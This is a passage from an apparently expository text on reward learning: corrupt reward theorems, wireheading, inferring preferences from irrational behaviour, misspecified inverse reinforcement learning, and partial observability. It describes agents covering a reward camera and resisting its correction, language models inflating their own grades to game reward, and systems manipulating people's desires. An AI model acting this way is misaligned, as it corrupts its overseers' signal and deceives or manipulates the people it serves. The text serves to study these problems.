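The same readings also fit a true reward of 1 in either room and 0 in the other. These are the worst cases because no two rewards can differ by more than 1. The robot's regret per step is x if the kitchen is the good room and 1 − x if the bathroom is, so its worst-case regret is max(x, 1 − x). A robot that stands in the shower forever has a worst-case regret of 1. So does a robot that never leaves the kitchen, even though that is what the owner in the original example wants. The robot achieves the lowest possible worst-case regret, 1/2, by dividing its time equally between the rooms, for instance by tossing a coin at every step.

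Everitt and colleagues make the same point with an example about baking cakes. A robot that suspects the shower reading is corrupt might bake cakes instead, but the reading for cakes could be the corrupt one and the reading for the shower correct.

With more rooms, the worst-case regret exceeds the theorem's lower bound. In a house with ten rooms, any policy spends, on average, at most a tenth of its time in at least one room. The readings are consistent with a true reward of 1 in that room and 0 in all the others, which would give the policy a regret of at least 0.9 per step on average.

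### What the result depends on

The theorem assumes that the sensor may err in any way, that its readings are the learner's only evidence about the reward, and that the learner is judged by its worst-case performance. A designer could try to avoid any of these assumptions.

To illustrate the first of these, suppose the owner is certain that the kitchen sensor is accurate, so only the bathroom is in doubt. If the robot stays in the kitchen, its regret is at most 0.2 per step, because the bathroom can be worth at most 1 and the kitchen is worth 0.8. Spending a fifth of its time in the bathroom reduces the worst case further, to 0.16. One reliable reading therefore cuts the lowest worst-case regret the robot can achieve from 0.5 to 0.16, even though the robot still knows nothing about the bathroom's true reward.

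Other evidence could help, such as a note from the owner that reads "clean the kitchen", but the note is a reward channel too. If the learner must allow for any possible error in both the note and the sensor, it still cannot identify the true reward.

A learner that judges policies by their average result may have good reason to choose one over another. Suppose it gives the original world a probability of 90% and the reversed world 10%. Staying in the kitchen then has an expected regret of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 per step, against 0.72 for standing in the shower. This is consistent with the theorem, but the 90% came from the learner's initial beliefs, and no reading can change it because both worlds produce the same readings.

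Descriptions of the theorem sometimes omit these premises. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) cites it as showing that the true reward function is unlearnable. That is correct for the class that contains every corruption function, but Everitt and colleagues also proved that a learner can find the true reward function in some smaller classes. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) states the result more exactly, saying that CRMDPs are unlearnable in general but that additional assumptions can lead to learnable subclasses.

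### Two wrong readings are enough

The class of corruption functions is unrealistically wide, an obvious objection, since robot designers don't expect sensors to be wrong everywhere and in every possible way. Everitt and colleagues call the theorem "not surprising", because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between the observed reward and the true one. Their next result, Theorem 16, therefore allows very little corruption.

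Each state is assumed to be either *safe*, meaning its reading is certainly correct, or *risky*, and at most q of the risky states are corrupt. Three more assumptions make the environment easy: the learner can get from any state to any other, it can stay in any state for as long as it likes, and good states are common. Specifically, for any δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of them are worth 1/2 or more. Without the last assumption, the learner might face a house in which only one room is worth anything, and a corrupt sensor makes that room look worthless too.

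Everitt and colleagues consider two learners, each with a *prior* that assigns an initial probability to every CRMDP in the class. The *RL agent* maximises the expected observed reward. The *CR agent* (for "corrupt reward") maximises the expected true reward and uses observed rewards only as evidence about it. If it infers that a state's high observed reward is probably corrupt, it avoids that state.

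Cross and colleagues give the example of an RL agent that controls two switches at a railway junction. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the setting valued at 0 makes two trains collide. An agent whose values match theirs, except that it values the collision at 1, will cause the collision. Cross and colleagues proved that in a finite world where people consider no state perfect, an error in one state can be enough to make an optimiser produce the worst possible outcome, however many states there are.

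The CR agent does not take the readings at face value, so one would expect it to do better. But Theorem 16 shows that for any number n of risky states (at least two), there is a class with at most two corrupt states and an easy environment in which both agents have a long-run average regret of

1 − 1/n

per step in the worst case. With 1,000 risky states, that is 0.999 out of a possible 1, even though at least 998 of the readings are correct.

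For example, suppose a house has ten rooms, all of them risky, and the robot can move from any room to any other in a single action. The possible rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The robot visits every room and gets a reading of 0.1 in room 1, 0.2 in room 2, and so on up to 1 in room 10. It knows that at most two readings are wrong.

Suppose the robot concludes that room 10 is probably the best and settles there. The following world is in the class and fits everything the robot has seen:

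| | Room 1 | Rooms 2 to 9 | Room 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 1 |
| True reward | 1 | as observed | 0.1 |

Only two sensors are wrong, and the true rewards are the same ten numbers as the readings in a different order, so good rooms are as common as the assumption requires. The robot collects 0.1 per step when it could have collected 1, a regret of 0.9. It can never discover the error, because it would have seen the same ten readings if every sensor had been correct.

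A robot that distrusts the highest reading might settle in room 7 instead. The proof then uses a world where room 7 is really worth 0.1, room 1 is worth 1, and all the other readings are correct. A robot that prefers the lowest reading and settles in room 1 fails in the world where no sensor is wrong, because room 1 really is worth 0.1 there. For each room the robot might choose, the class contains a world with the same readings in which that room is the worst.

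Safe states do not help the robot in this construction, because they all have the lowest true reward and a correct reading in a safe state gives no information about the risky ones. To detect the swapped rooms, the robot would need some way to observe a room's reward from outside that room.

The result for the CR agent requires a prior under which, in at least one CRMDP in the class, the agent expects a strictly higher true reward from one state than from every other after seeing the readings for all the states. The proof relies on the agent having this single preferred state. Nearly every prior meets the condition, except some highly uniform ones that can leave states tied for the highest expected reward. The result for the RL agent needs no condition on the prior, only that a single state has a reading of 1, because the RL agent will go to that state.

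Theorem 16 is weaker than the No Free Lunch theorem in one respect. It shows that a bad class exists for each number of risky states, whereas the No Free Lunch theorem covers every policy in the unrestricted class. Theorem 16 also applies a worst-case standard to an agent that maximises an average. If the CR agent's prior gives the swapped world a probability of 1%, this adds only 0.009 to its expected regret per step, and the agent is right to stay in room 10 given its prior. The theorem matters mainly because it shows that such an agent can't always correct a bad prior by learning. In this class, the agent gets no new information after its first tour of the house.

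A much simpler robot, which keeps moving between the ten rooms at random, does better in the worst case. Because good rooms are common, it collects at least 0.55 reward per step on average, so its regret is at most 0.45. The CR agent loses so much because it relies on a single room. *Quantilisation* makes use of this difference by choosing at random among fairly good options.

### The goal or its measurement

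A related ambiguity arises even if every reading so far has been correct. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that learns its goal from observations. If people send a large reward to show that they are satisfied with something in the world, the agent may conclude that the sending of the reward satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that".

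Michael Cohen explained the argument with a thought experiment in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview. Imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how good the state of the world is. The box is never wrong. A camera films the display, and a program converts the image into a reward for an AI agent. The agent can explain its past rewards in at least two ways:

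- the reward equals the number on the box (the *distal* model);
- the reward equals the number the camera sees (the *proximal* model).

Both models fit every past reward perfectly as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, but they lead to different plans. An agent that uses the distal model should improve the world, while one that uses the proximal model could instead hold a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

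The agent can test the models this way. If the box shows 0.4 and the paper shows 1, the agent receives a reward of 1, so the distal model's prediction was wrong and the proximal model's was correct. The agent then has a reason to control what the camera sees and to stop anyone from removing the paper. Researchers often call such interference *wireheading*.

In the terms of Everitt and colleagues, covering the camera puts the agent in a corrupt state, where the true reward is 0.4 and the observed reward is 1. A CR agent could accept this description, since it distinguishes the observed reward from the true one. The test would then refute nothing, because the reading fits two explanations: people care about the number on the box and the reading was corrupt, or they care about the number the camera sees and the reading was correct. The reward signal cannot show which is true, so a CR agent that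 leaves the camera alone must do so because of its prior or some other evidence.

Whether an agent would run the test depends on several further premises, which Cohen discusses in the interview. One is that the agent can form hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person can. Cohen argues that a very capable agent will need this skill. For example, an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games 50 times each has to spend its first few attempts at each game finding out what earns a reward.

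The agent must also understand the value of information. If one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and only the next five rewards matter, a test is a waste of time. If both are plausible and the agent will be acting for years, a quick test is worthwhile. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent for which this premise fails. The agent values each plan according to the most pessimistic of the models it takes seriously. Under one of those models, tampering would earn little because it would not satisfy the people in charge, so the agent gives tampering a low value and never tries it. Cohen and Hutter present this as only a plausible motivation for pessimism.

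Another premise is that the agent doesn't start with a strong bias towards the distal model. Cohen thinks a chess program probably would have such a bias, because "I get a reward for winning at chess" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving a planet, a computer that simulates a chessboard and a process inside the computer that decides who has won. But an agent that works in the real world already needs to understand cameras and computers, so the proximal model adds little complexity to what it knows.

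Finally, tests must require few resources, and the agent must be able to gain lasting control of the channel despite human resistance. These last premises concern what the agent can do more than whether it can identify the true reward. If they fail, the agent may still be unable to tell the two goals apart, but the ambiguity does less damage.

One of the interviewers suggested showing the agent examples of tampering during training and marking the resulting rewards as not real. Cohen replied that this would only change the proximal model slightly. If people press a button to cancel a reward, all the data fit the new hypothesis that the reward equals the number the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. He conceded that many such complications might eventually make the proximal model too complex for the agent to take seriously, and said he would like people to investigate this.

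The main objection to the argument is that it misdescribes what training on rewards does. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argues that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. A robot rewarded each time it puts rubbish in a bin gets better at noticing and collecting rubbish, but it need not come to care about the reward itself. If the robot later discovers the button that delivers the reward, it may even avoid pressing it, because it can foresee that doing so would train it to press buttons and leave rubbish on the floor. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, Turner thinks agents would aim at reward only under premises too narrow to apply to future systems, while the writer Gwern has argued that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at it.

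One reply draws on Cohen's video games. In each new game, the agent must work out from its rewards what counts as success and then pursue it, so it is already choosing its actions to obtain reward, whatever its deeper motives. This seems right for the games, but it is less clear that an agent with this skill would use it to seize control of the reward channel when it already has a task it understands.

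Turner's objection does not apply to the RL agent of Everitt and colleagues, which maximises expected observed reward by definition. For a neural network shaped step by step by training, it is an empirical question what the network ends up pursuing. Turner has also become less sceptical that language models could pursue reward, since they learn what "reward" means from text before reinforcement learning begins, and training could then strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have. The objection does not affect the identification problem, however. The robot's rewards fit "collect rubbish" and "obtain reward" equally well, and Turner claims that training will tend to favour "collect rubbish" for reasons other than fit.

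Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied a very simple case of control over the channel. They first proved that if an agent can always tamper to guarantee the maximum observed reward of 1, while honest work earns at most r < 1 per step, then tampering is better by at least 1 − r at any discount rate. Tampering earns at least 1 − r more in the current step, and honest work can't make up the difference later because the agent can keep tampering and receive the maximum reward at every later step.

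They then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do three tasks and grade their own answers. When the grade served as the reward, Llama's average reward for summarising news articles rose to about 0.95, while the measured quality of its summaries stayed at about 0.05. With an external score as the reward, quality was about 0.20. Self-grading alone does not explain the difference, because the models overrated their summaries by about 0.55 when their grades had no effect on the reward and by 0.92 when the grades counted.

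The inflation was much smaller, about 0.20, when the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. On simple arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades but still answered about 75% of the questions correctly. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat good work and inflated grades as separate sources of reward.

These results fit both Turner's account and Cohen's. A model would write high grades whether it had formed the goal of obtaining reward or training had merely strengthened its habit of writing them.

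## Inferring the reward of a person whose rationality is unknown

Some learners get no reward signal and must infer the reward function from what a person does. This behaviour is also a reward channel, and it can be corrupt either because the learner misreads what the person did or because the person failed to do what serves their own goals. The earlier results about demonstrators avoided both problems by assuming that the learner saw every action correctly and knew exactly how the demonstrator chose.

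### A misread action

AI safety researchers have disagreed about whether a corrupt signal can mislead a learner that watches people. Everitt and colleagues report both views from conversations at conferences. Some researchers think such a learner is safe because it uses what it perceives only as evidence about the true reward, so it gains nothing by corrupting that evidence. Others think it is as vulnerable as any other learner because it sees only actions that depend on the reward function, not the function itself. Everitt and colleagues constructed an example that supports the second view.

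The example can be set in the two-room flat. The owner has a remote control with a "kitchen" button and a "bathroom" button. The robot can go to either room by itself, or wait for the owner to direct it with a button. The buttons are unreliable, and they affect the robot's movement only when it is in the bathroom.

Whenever the robot waits in the bathroom, its camera shows the owner pressing "bathroom", and half the time the robot ends up in the kitchen. Two hypotheses explain this.

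| | Faulty camera | Working camera |
|---|---|---|
| Room the owner prefers | Kitchen | Bathroom |
| Button the owner presses | "Kitchen" | "Bathroom" |
| Button the camera shows | "Bathroom" | "Bathroom" |
| Chance of ending up in the kitchen | 50% | 50% |

The robot can't tell whether the camera is faulty and the "kitchen" button works half the time, or the camera is fine and the "bathroom" button fails half the time, because both would produce the same observations. A robot that assumes faulty cameras are rarer than working ones will infer that the owner prefers the bathroom and stay there forever, which is the worst thing it could do if the camera is in fact faulty.

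The example works only because the robot is unsure about the buttons as well as the camera. If it knew that the "kitchen" button works half the time and that the "bathroom" button sends it to the kitchen less often, it could tell that the camera was wrong from ending up in the kitchen half the time. Everitt and colleagues needed a much more elaborate example here than for the robot in the shower, so they think learners that watch people may be less vulnerable.

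### Planners and rewards

Better cameras would solve the owner's problem with the remote control. They would not help with an owner who presses the wrong button.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p that turns reward functions into policies. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. One planner returns the best policy for any reward function, and the Boltzmann-rational model is another. A *planner-reward pair* (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

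Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner has perfect knowledge of the environment and of the person's policy. It can predict what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would teach it nothing. Its remaining task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. It also gives little information about the planner, since it is compatible with any planner that produces it for some reward function.

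In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods such as chocolate. Psychologists call this *anchoring* and explain it as an error by people who care about the goods and not about the digits. But people would make the same purchases if they were making no error and really did want to pay more for chocolate after thinking of a high number.

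Watching a person in more environments doesn't settle what they want if their rationality is unknown. The experimenter could infer what an agent wanted from its routes through Amin and Singh's mazes because the experimenter knew that the agent always took the best route. If the planner could be anything, a strange route may reflect a strange desire or a strange way of pursuing an ordinary one. Armstrong and Mindermann treat the person's policy as a corrupted version of the optimal policy, so Everitt and colleagues' No Free Lunch theorem also applies.

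They also connect the result to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions. The same gap appears in probability theory. To judge how well a reward function explains a policy, a learner has to average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p).

The sum has no value until someone supplies P(p), the probability of each planner.

### Five explanations of the same behaviour

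Most of the compatible pairs are absurd, and three absurd ones matter for the rest of the argument. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. They need a few definitions:

- 0 is the reward function that gives zero for everything.
- p_π is the indifferent planner, which returns π for every reward function.
- p_g is the greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
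- R_π gives 1 for the action that π takes in each state and 0 for every other action.
- −p is the planner that treats each reward function as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R).

Suppose the owner wants a clean kitchen and usually goes there to clean it, with some lapses. The table lists five explanations of this behavior, starting with the sensible one, (ṗ, Ṙ).

| Pair | What the owner wants | How the owner chooses |
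|---|---|---|
| (ṗ, Ṙ) | A clean kitchen | Fairly well, with human mistakes |
| (p_π, 0) | Nothing | Follows π regardless |
| (p_g, R_π) | To do exactly what they do | Takes the best immediate action |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | To avoid doing exactly what they do | Takes the worst immediate action |
| (−ṗ, −Ṙ) | A dirty kitchen | Pursues the opposite of what they want |

The last row yields π because the two minus signs cancel: −ṗ(−Ṙ) = ṗ(Ṙ) = π. In that row, the owner hates a clean kitchen but cleans it anyway, with the same skill and lapses as someone who loves one.

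All five pairs predict the same behaviour, but a robot designed to help would act differently under each. Under (p_π, 0), the reward is zero whatever the robot does. Under (p_g, R_π), the owner has never made a mistake, so the robot should support the lapses as much as the cleaning. Under (−p_g, −R_π), every action the owner takes is a mistake. A robot acting on the last row would make the kitchen as dirty as it could.

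### Why simplicity does not pick out the sensible pair

People who work on machine learning rarely worry about No Free Lunch theorems, because their standard answer is to prefer simple hypotheses. Infinitely many rules fit the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, but "add 2" is simpler than the rest and probably right. One might hope that preferring simplicity would also rule out the hypothesis that an owner secretly hates clean kitchens.

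Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a description of an object. A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program that prints it is much shorter than the record itself. A simplicity prior gives an object of complexity K a weight of about 2^−K, so each additional bit of complexity halves the weight.

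Their argument starts from the observation that no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Anyone who has a program for p and R can print π by adding the instruction "apply p to R", so

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁,

where c₁ is the length of that instruction.

The degenerate pairs, for their part, are hardly more complex than the policy. To get (p_π, 0), take the program for π, add "return this whatever the reward function is" and attach a zero. To get (p_g, R_π), add a line that gives 1 for the action π takes and 0 otherwise, and a short loop that finds the highest reward. In each case

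K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + c₂.

Together, the two inequalities imply that a degenerate pair is at most c₁ + c₂ bits longer than any pair compatible with the behaviour, including the simplest one.

A similar argument applies to the opposite reward function. Adding two minus signs turns a program for (ṗ, Ṙ) into one for (−ṗ, −Ṙ), and adding two more turns it back, so the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most a few bits.

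The remaining premise is that the sensible pair is substantially more complex than the policy. If it is, a simplicity prior favours the degenerate pairs. For example, if the policy takes 1,000,000 bits to describe, a degenerate pair takes 1,000,100 and the sensible pair takes 1,000,500, then the degenerate pair is 2^400 times as probable as the sensible pair under the prior.

### The choice of language

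Complexity depends on the programming language. The argument fails, for example, in a language designed so that the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes a million characters. The complexities that two languages assign to an object differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages.

To exclude such languages, Armstrong and Mindermann consider four conversions, three from a compatible pair to each of the degenerate pairs and one from a pair to its negative. They call a language *c-reasonable* if none of these conversions ever adds more than c bits, and reasonable if c is intuitively low enough. They argue that ordinary languages are reasonable because the conversion steps, such as finding the largest of several numbers or changing a sign, take very little code.

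With this definition, the results about the degenerate pairs and the negative pair have short and complete proofs. But they depend heavily on the definition, which calls a language reasonable exactly when the conversions are simple to express in it. The definition leaves open whether an unreasonable language might be the right one to use. Researchers have no agreed account of what makes a language natural, but anyone who chose a language because it made human preferences easy to express would already be assuming what those preferences are.

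A small constant can also make a large difference to the prior, even between pairs of "comparable" complexity. If c is 10 bits, the prior may favour (ṗ, Ṙ) over (−ṗ, −Ṙ), or the reverse, by up to 1,024 to 1. The theorem does not determine which pair the prior favours, and that could depend on a detail of the language.

### Is the sensible pair really more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann present this premise as a conjecture. They could not prove it, because a proof would need a formal definition of a sensible pair, and anyone who had one would already have nearly solved the problem. They offer three qualitative arguments instead.

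They argue first that human irrationality is complicated. A planner has to specify how strong anchoring is, why it affects chocolate more than wine, and how it varies from person to person. For every situation, a sensible planner-reward pair implies a number for how far the person falls short of their own goals. In the degenerate pairs that number is trivial because the person either never loses anything or loses 1 at every step.

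A person's policy may be just as intricate, so they also need to show that the sensible pair contains information that the policy lacks. Their evidence is that people who look at the same behaviour disagree about what is rational. In a 1984 study by Joan Miller, Americans and Indians systematically explained the same actions differently. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate standard decision theory. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of survey questions can change how people describe their own values. If the sensible pair depends on who chooses it and when, the policy alone does not determine it.

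Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour, but they have not found one. The economists' idea of revealed preference, which assumes that people choose what they want, is often a fair approximation. But someone who fails to achieve a goal they could have achieved did not necessarily want to fail.

The conjecture would be false if brains worked by storing something like a reward function and planning to satisfy it. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might then be a simulation of that process, which would contain the true planner and reward function, so the sensible pair would be about as simple as the policy. But the degenerate pairs and the negative pair would still be within a few bits of the minimum, so simplicity would not favour any of these pairs over the others.

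It is also far from clear that a brain contains a reward function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects the assumptions that people approximately maximise expected utility, that utility or reward functions can represent their preferences, and that preferences adequately represent their values. Its reasons are that people have limited mental resources, hold values they cannot weigh on a single scale, and construct preferences as they go along. If that is right, the learner's goal is a useful summary of a person rather than a hidden fact about them, and someone has to decide what the summary should keep.

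Another objection is that the argument would also rule out relying on simplicity in physics, where it works. Instead of short laws and a description of the starting conditions, one could write "replay this recording" and attach a recording of everything that ever happens. But physicists use simplicity to predict things they have not yet observed, and it would work for human behaviour in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann's learner has already predicted all of the person's behaviour. The compatible pairs differ only in the interests they attribute to the person, and no prediction can test that difference.

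Changing the measure of complexity does not help much either. Penalising running time as well as length might count against (p_g, R_π), since the greedy planner has to run the policy once for each possible action, but (p_π, 0) takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that the greedy pairs can be fast if the planner can read the reward function's program and find the policy inside it. Penalising only the reward function favours the pair with reward 0, and penalising only the planner favours the greedy pairs. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a mixture that treats the person as indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the other half.

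### Looking inside the decision

The theorems concern behaviour, so other kinds of evidence might do better. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a game of poker between Alice and Bob. Alice has a full house, and only one possible hand for Bob, an unlikely one, would beat it. Bob has been playing very confidently, but Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Both reward functions explain the call, even though they are exact opposites in this hand.

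If Alice were a computer program, one could read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The code makes the difference obvious, as long as the variable called "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. That label might be misleading in a program, and a brain has no labels to read.

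Knowing an agent's entire algorithm may not be enough to infer its reward, even when the agent is trivial. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent whose entire algorithm is to press one button until someone outside presses a switch, then press a second button until the switch is pressed again, and so on. The agent might want the first button pressed, so that the switch causes it to make mistakes, or it might equally want to press whichever button the switch selects, and so never make one. In an online exchange with Armstrong, the researcher Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. Byrnes guessed that it would not, unless one also had a function that took a snapshot of the model and returned the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

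### Normative assumptions

People nevertheless judge what others want and when they are mistaken all the time, and they often agree. *Normative assumptions: regret*, an online essay about the same formalism, observes that almost everyone regards anchoring as a bias rather than a human value. These judgements also seem to help people predict one another.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and reply that their theorem applies to people as much as to machines. If people reach similar conclusions from behaviour that is compatible with every reward function, they must share assumptions they did not get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. A follow-up essay, *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, defines them as assumptions that can distinguish between two planner-reward pairs that produce the same policy.

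One candidate assumption is that people's expressions of regret are accurate. If the owner buys an expensive mop after seeing a large number and says the next day, "I wish I hadn't", the assumption counts against every pair in which the owner wanted the purchase. Without the assumption, the remark proves nothing, because speaking is also behaviour. Under the pair (p_g, R_π), the owner said those words because they enjoyed saying them at that moment.

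A broader version would trust whatever people say about their values. This would give the learner far more evidence, but people lie, mislead and leave things out, so someone has to specify when to believe them. A learner could also rely on agreement between observers, and treat anchoring as a bias because nearly everyone considers it one. The studies of Americans and Indians suggest that this standard would sometimes give different answers in different places.

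Some researchers have tried to derive human biases by assuming that they are the best a mind can do with limited time and computing power in the environment where it evolved. This would give a learner a principled prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann think the derivation would be extremely hard to carry out, and they object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

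The choice of assumption also determines what counts as manipulation. Suppose an advertising system shows people adverts that override their judgement and then records that they bought the product. The sales figures fit two explanations. If we assume that people are always rational, the adverts gave them a new desire, which the purchase satisfied. If we assume that their desires stayed the same, the adverts made them act against their own interests.

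Even a system that thinks the first account very unlikely may act on it. Suppose the person's original desires can yield at most 0.5 per step. The system could instead induce a new desire that is easy to satisfy completely, yielding 1 per step, through behaviour that still yields 0.49 by the original standard. If the system gives a 5% chance that the new desire is genuine, manipulation has an expected value of 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.49 ≈ 0.52, which is more than 0.5. When the person is not fully rational to begin with, the system gains even without inducing a new desire, because it can push them to pursue their original desires more efficiently. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot devoted to people's preferences would override anyone whose choices are not fully rational. They admit that their formalism does not yet capture ideas such as self-determination.

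### When the assumed planner is wrong

In practice, researchers usually fit a reward function by assuming that people are optimal or Boltzmann-rational, without saying that this is a normative assumption. This goes wrong when people repeatedly make the same mistake. Suppose a person on a diet would be better off by 1 unit if they walked past the bakery, but they go in every day. With a reliability of 1, the Boltzmann model gives this mistake a probability of 27% on any one day and about two in a million on ten days in a row, so the learner will conclude that the person wants the cake.

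In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which errors of this kind are harmless. Their learner assumes that a model f links reward functions to behaviour, while the person actually follows a different model g. With unlimited data, the learner settles on some reward function R_H for which f(R_H) = g(Ṙ), where Ṙ is the true reward. They use two standards for harmlessness. The weaker requires R_H and Ṙ to have the same optimal policies in the environment where the learner watched the person. The stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

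| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong reliability parameter only |
| Maximises reward plus entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong entropy weight only |

The third model is the demonstrator that Cao and colleagues studied.

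Suppose the owner picks the better of two options 90% of the time, whatever is at stake. A learner that assumes Boltzmann errors will infer that the better option's reward is always higher by log 9, or about 2.2. It will infer that the owner prefers the blue mug to the green one and prefers putting out a fire to letting it burn, so it will choose correctly in both cases. But it will assign the two choices equal importance, so it will misjudge any policy that gets one right at the expense of the other.

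A wrong reliability parameter is less harmful. If people are twice as reliable as assumed, the learner infers reward differences twice as large as the true ones, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

No row covers the dieter. The Boltzmann model can handle many kinds of error, but only when the best action is still the most common one, which it is not under a systematic bias.

The learner must also have the right discount factor and the right model of how actions lead to new states. Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that none of the three models guarantees the right optimal policies if either is wrong. A nearly correct discount factor does not always give a nearly correct reward function, although they presumed then that it would. Skalse and Abate (2024) concluded in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the model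 can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

The two-room flat shows how this can happen. The owner, who has a discount factor of 0.9 and maximises reward plus entropy with a weight of 1, heads for the kitchen 80% of the time from either room. The learner assumes the discount factor is 0.89. One reward function that fits the behaviour under this assumption makes the kitchen worth 200 less than the bathroom in the long run but gives a large immediate reward for heading to the kitchen. That reward offsets a discounted loss of 0.89 × 200 = 178, but with the true discount factor the loss is 180. The extra loss of 2 is greater than the 1.39 by which the owner preferred heading for the kitchen, so the best policy under the learned reward is to stay in the bathroom.

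A learner that avoided such extreme reward functions would not make this mistake. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their negative results may not hold if the set of possible reward functions is small enough. For example, if the reward is known to come from a single event, the discount factor does not affect which policy is best.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure how far the inferred reward function is from the true one on a scale where 0 means that the two rank policies identically and 1 is the greatest possible distance. They proved that with any mistake in the discount factor or the environment model, however small, the error cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5. Two reward functions about 0.5 apart are almost unrelated.

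Skalse and Abate also considered small differences in the behaviour itself. If the owner chooses the kitchen 50.1% of the time and the learner's estimate is 49.9%, the learner infers the opposite preference, an error of 1 on their scale. Any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward has this weakness. But the proof relies on people who are almost indifferent, and they expect reward functions like this owner's to be unlikely. An owner this indifferent would also lose very little if the robot went to the wrong room.

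### Learning the biases from data

The obvious remedy is to model people better. Researchers have built learners that allow for particular biases, including short-sightedness, aversion to risk and *hyperbolic discounting*, in which people put too much weight on the immediate present. Some of these learners infer the bias and the preferences together. This is possible because the researchers restrict the planner to a small family, so a choice that is likely under one planner may be nearly impossible under another. For instance, the dieter might take a longer route in the morning to avoid the bakery. Someone who simply wants cake would have little reason to do this, but someone who knows they would give in at the door has a good one.

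A more ambitious plan is to learn the planner itself. Armstrong and Mindermann thought this approach promising and mention two assumptions that make it possible. The learner can start from a Boltzmann-rational planner and adjust it to fit the person's behaviour, which assumes that people are not too far from rational. Or it can learn what mistakes people make on tasks where their goals are already known, and apply this to other tasks. Rohin Shah and colleagues tested the approach in 2019, learning the planner and the reward function in separate steps, but ran into significant practical difficulties, according to Skalse and Abate.

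Skalse and Abate also describe experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2021), who tried many models of human bias from psychology. A wrong model could lead to large errors in the inferred reward, as the theorems would suggest, but the errors shrank as the model improved. This improvement is consistent with the theorems, which describe the worst case over all reward functions.

Skalse (2025), in a doctoral thesis with the same title as the second of the 2024 papers, expects every realistic model of human behaviour to contain some error, except perhaps in very narrow domains. How accurate a model must be depends on how fast the errors shrink for the reward functions that people have. A mostly accurate model may be good enough if they shrink quickly, but otherwise Skalse thinks the problem could be impossible to solve in practice.

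## Feedback from evaluators who see only part of what happened

People who choose sensibly can still give misleading feedback if they are wrong about what happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. They sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, so their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour.

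A learner that knew what these people believed could have taken their approval as evidence that they liked grasping. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out how much of the true reward such a learner can recover.

### The evaluator's beliefs

Let a *history* be the full sequence of states that an AI system passes through, and let G(s) be the true return of history s. The evaluator sees only an observation o, such as a log or a video, and forms a belief B(s|o), the probability that s is what really happened. The observation is then worth its expected return under this belief:

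(BG)(o) = Σₛ B(s|o) G(s).

Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator makes Boltzmann errors when comparing observations, just as under full observation, but uses these expected returns instead of the true ones.

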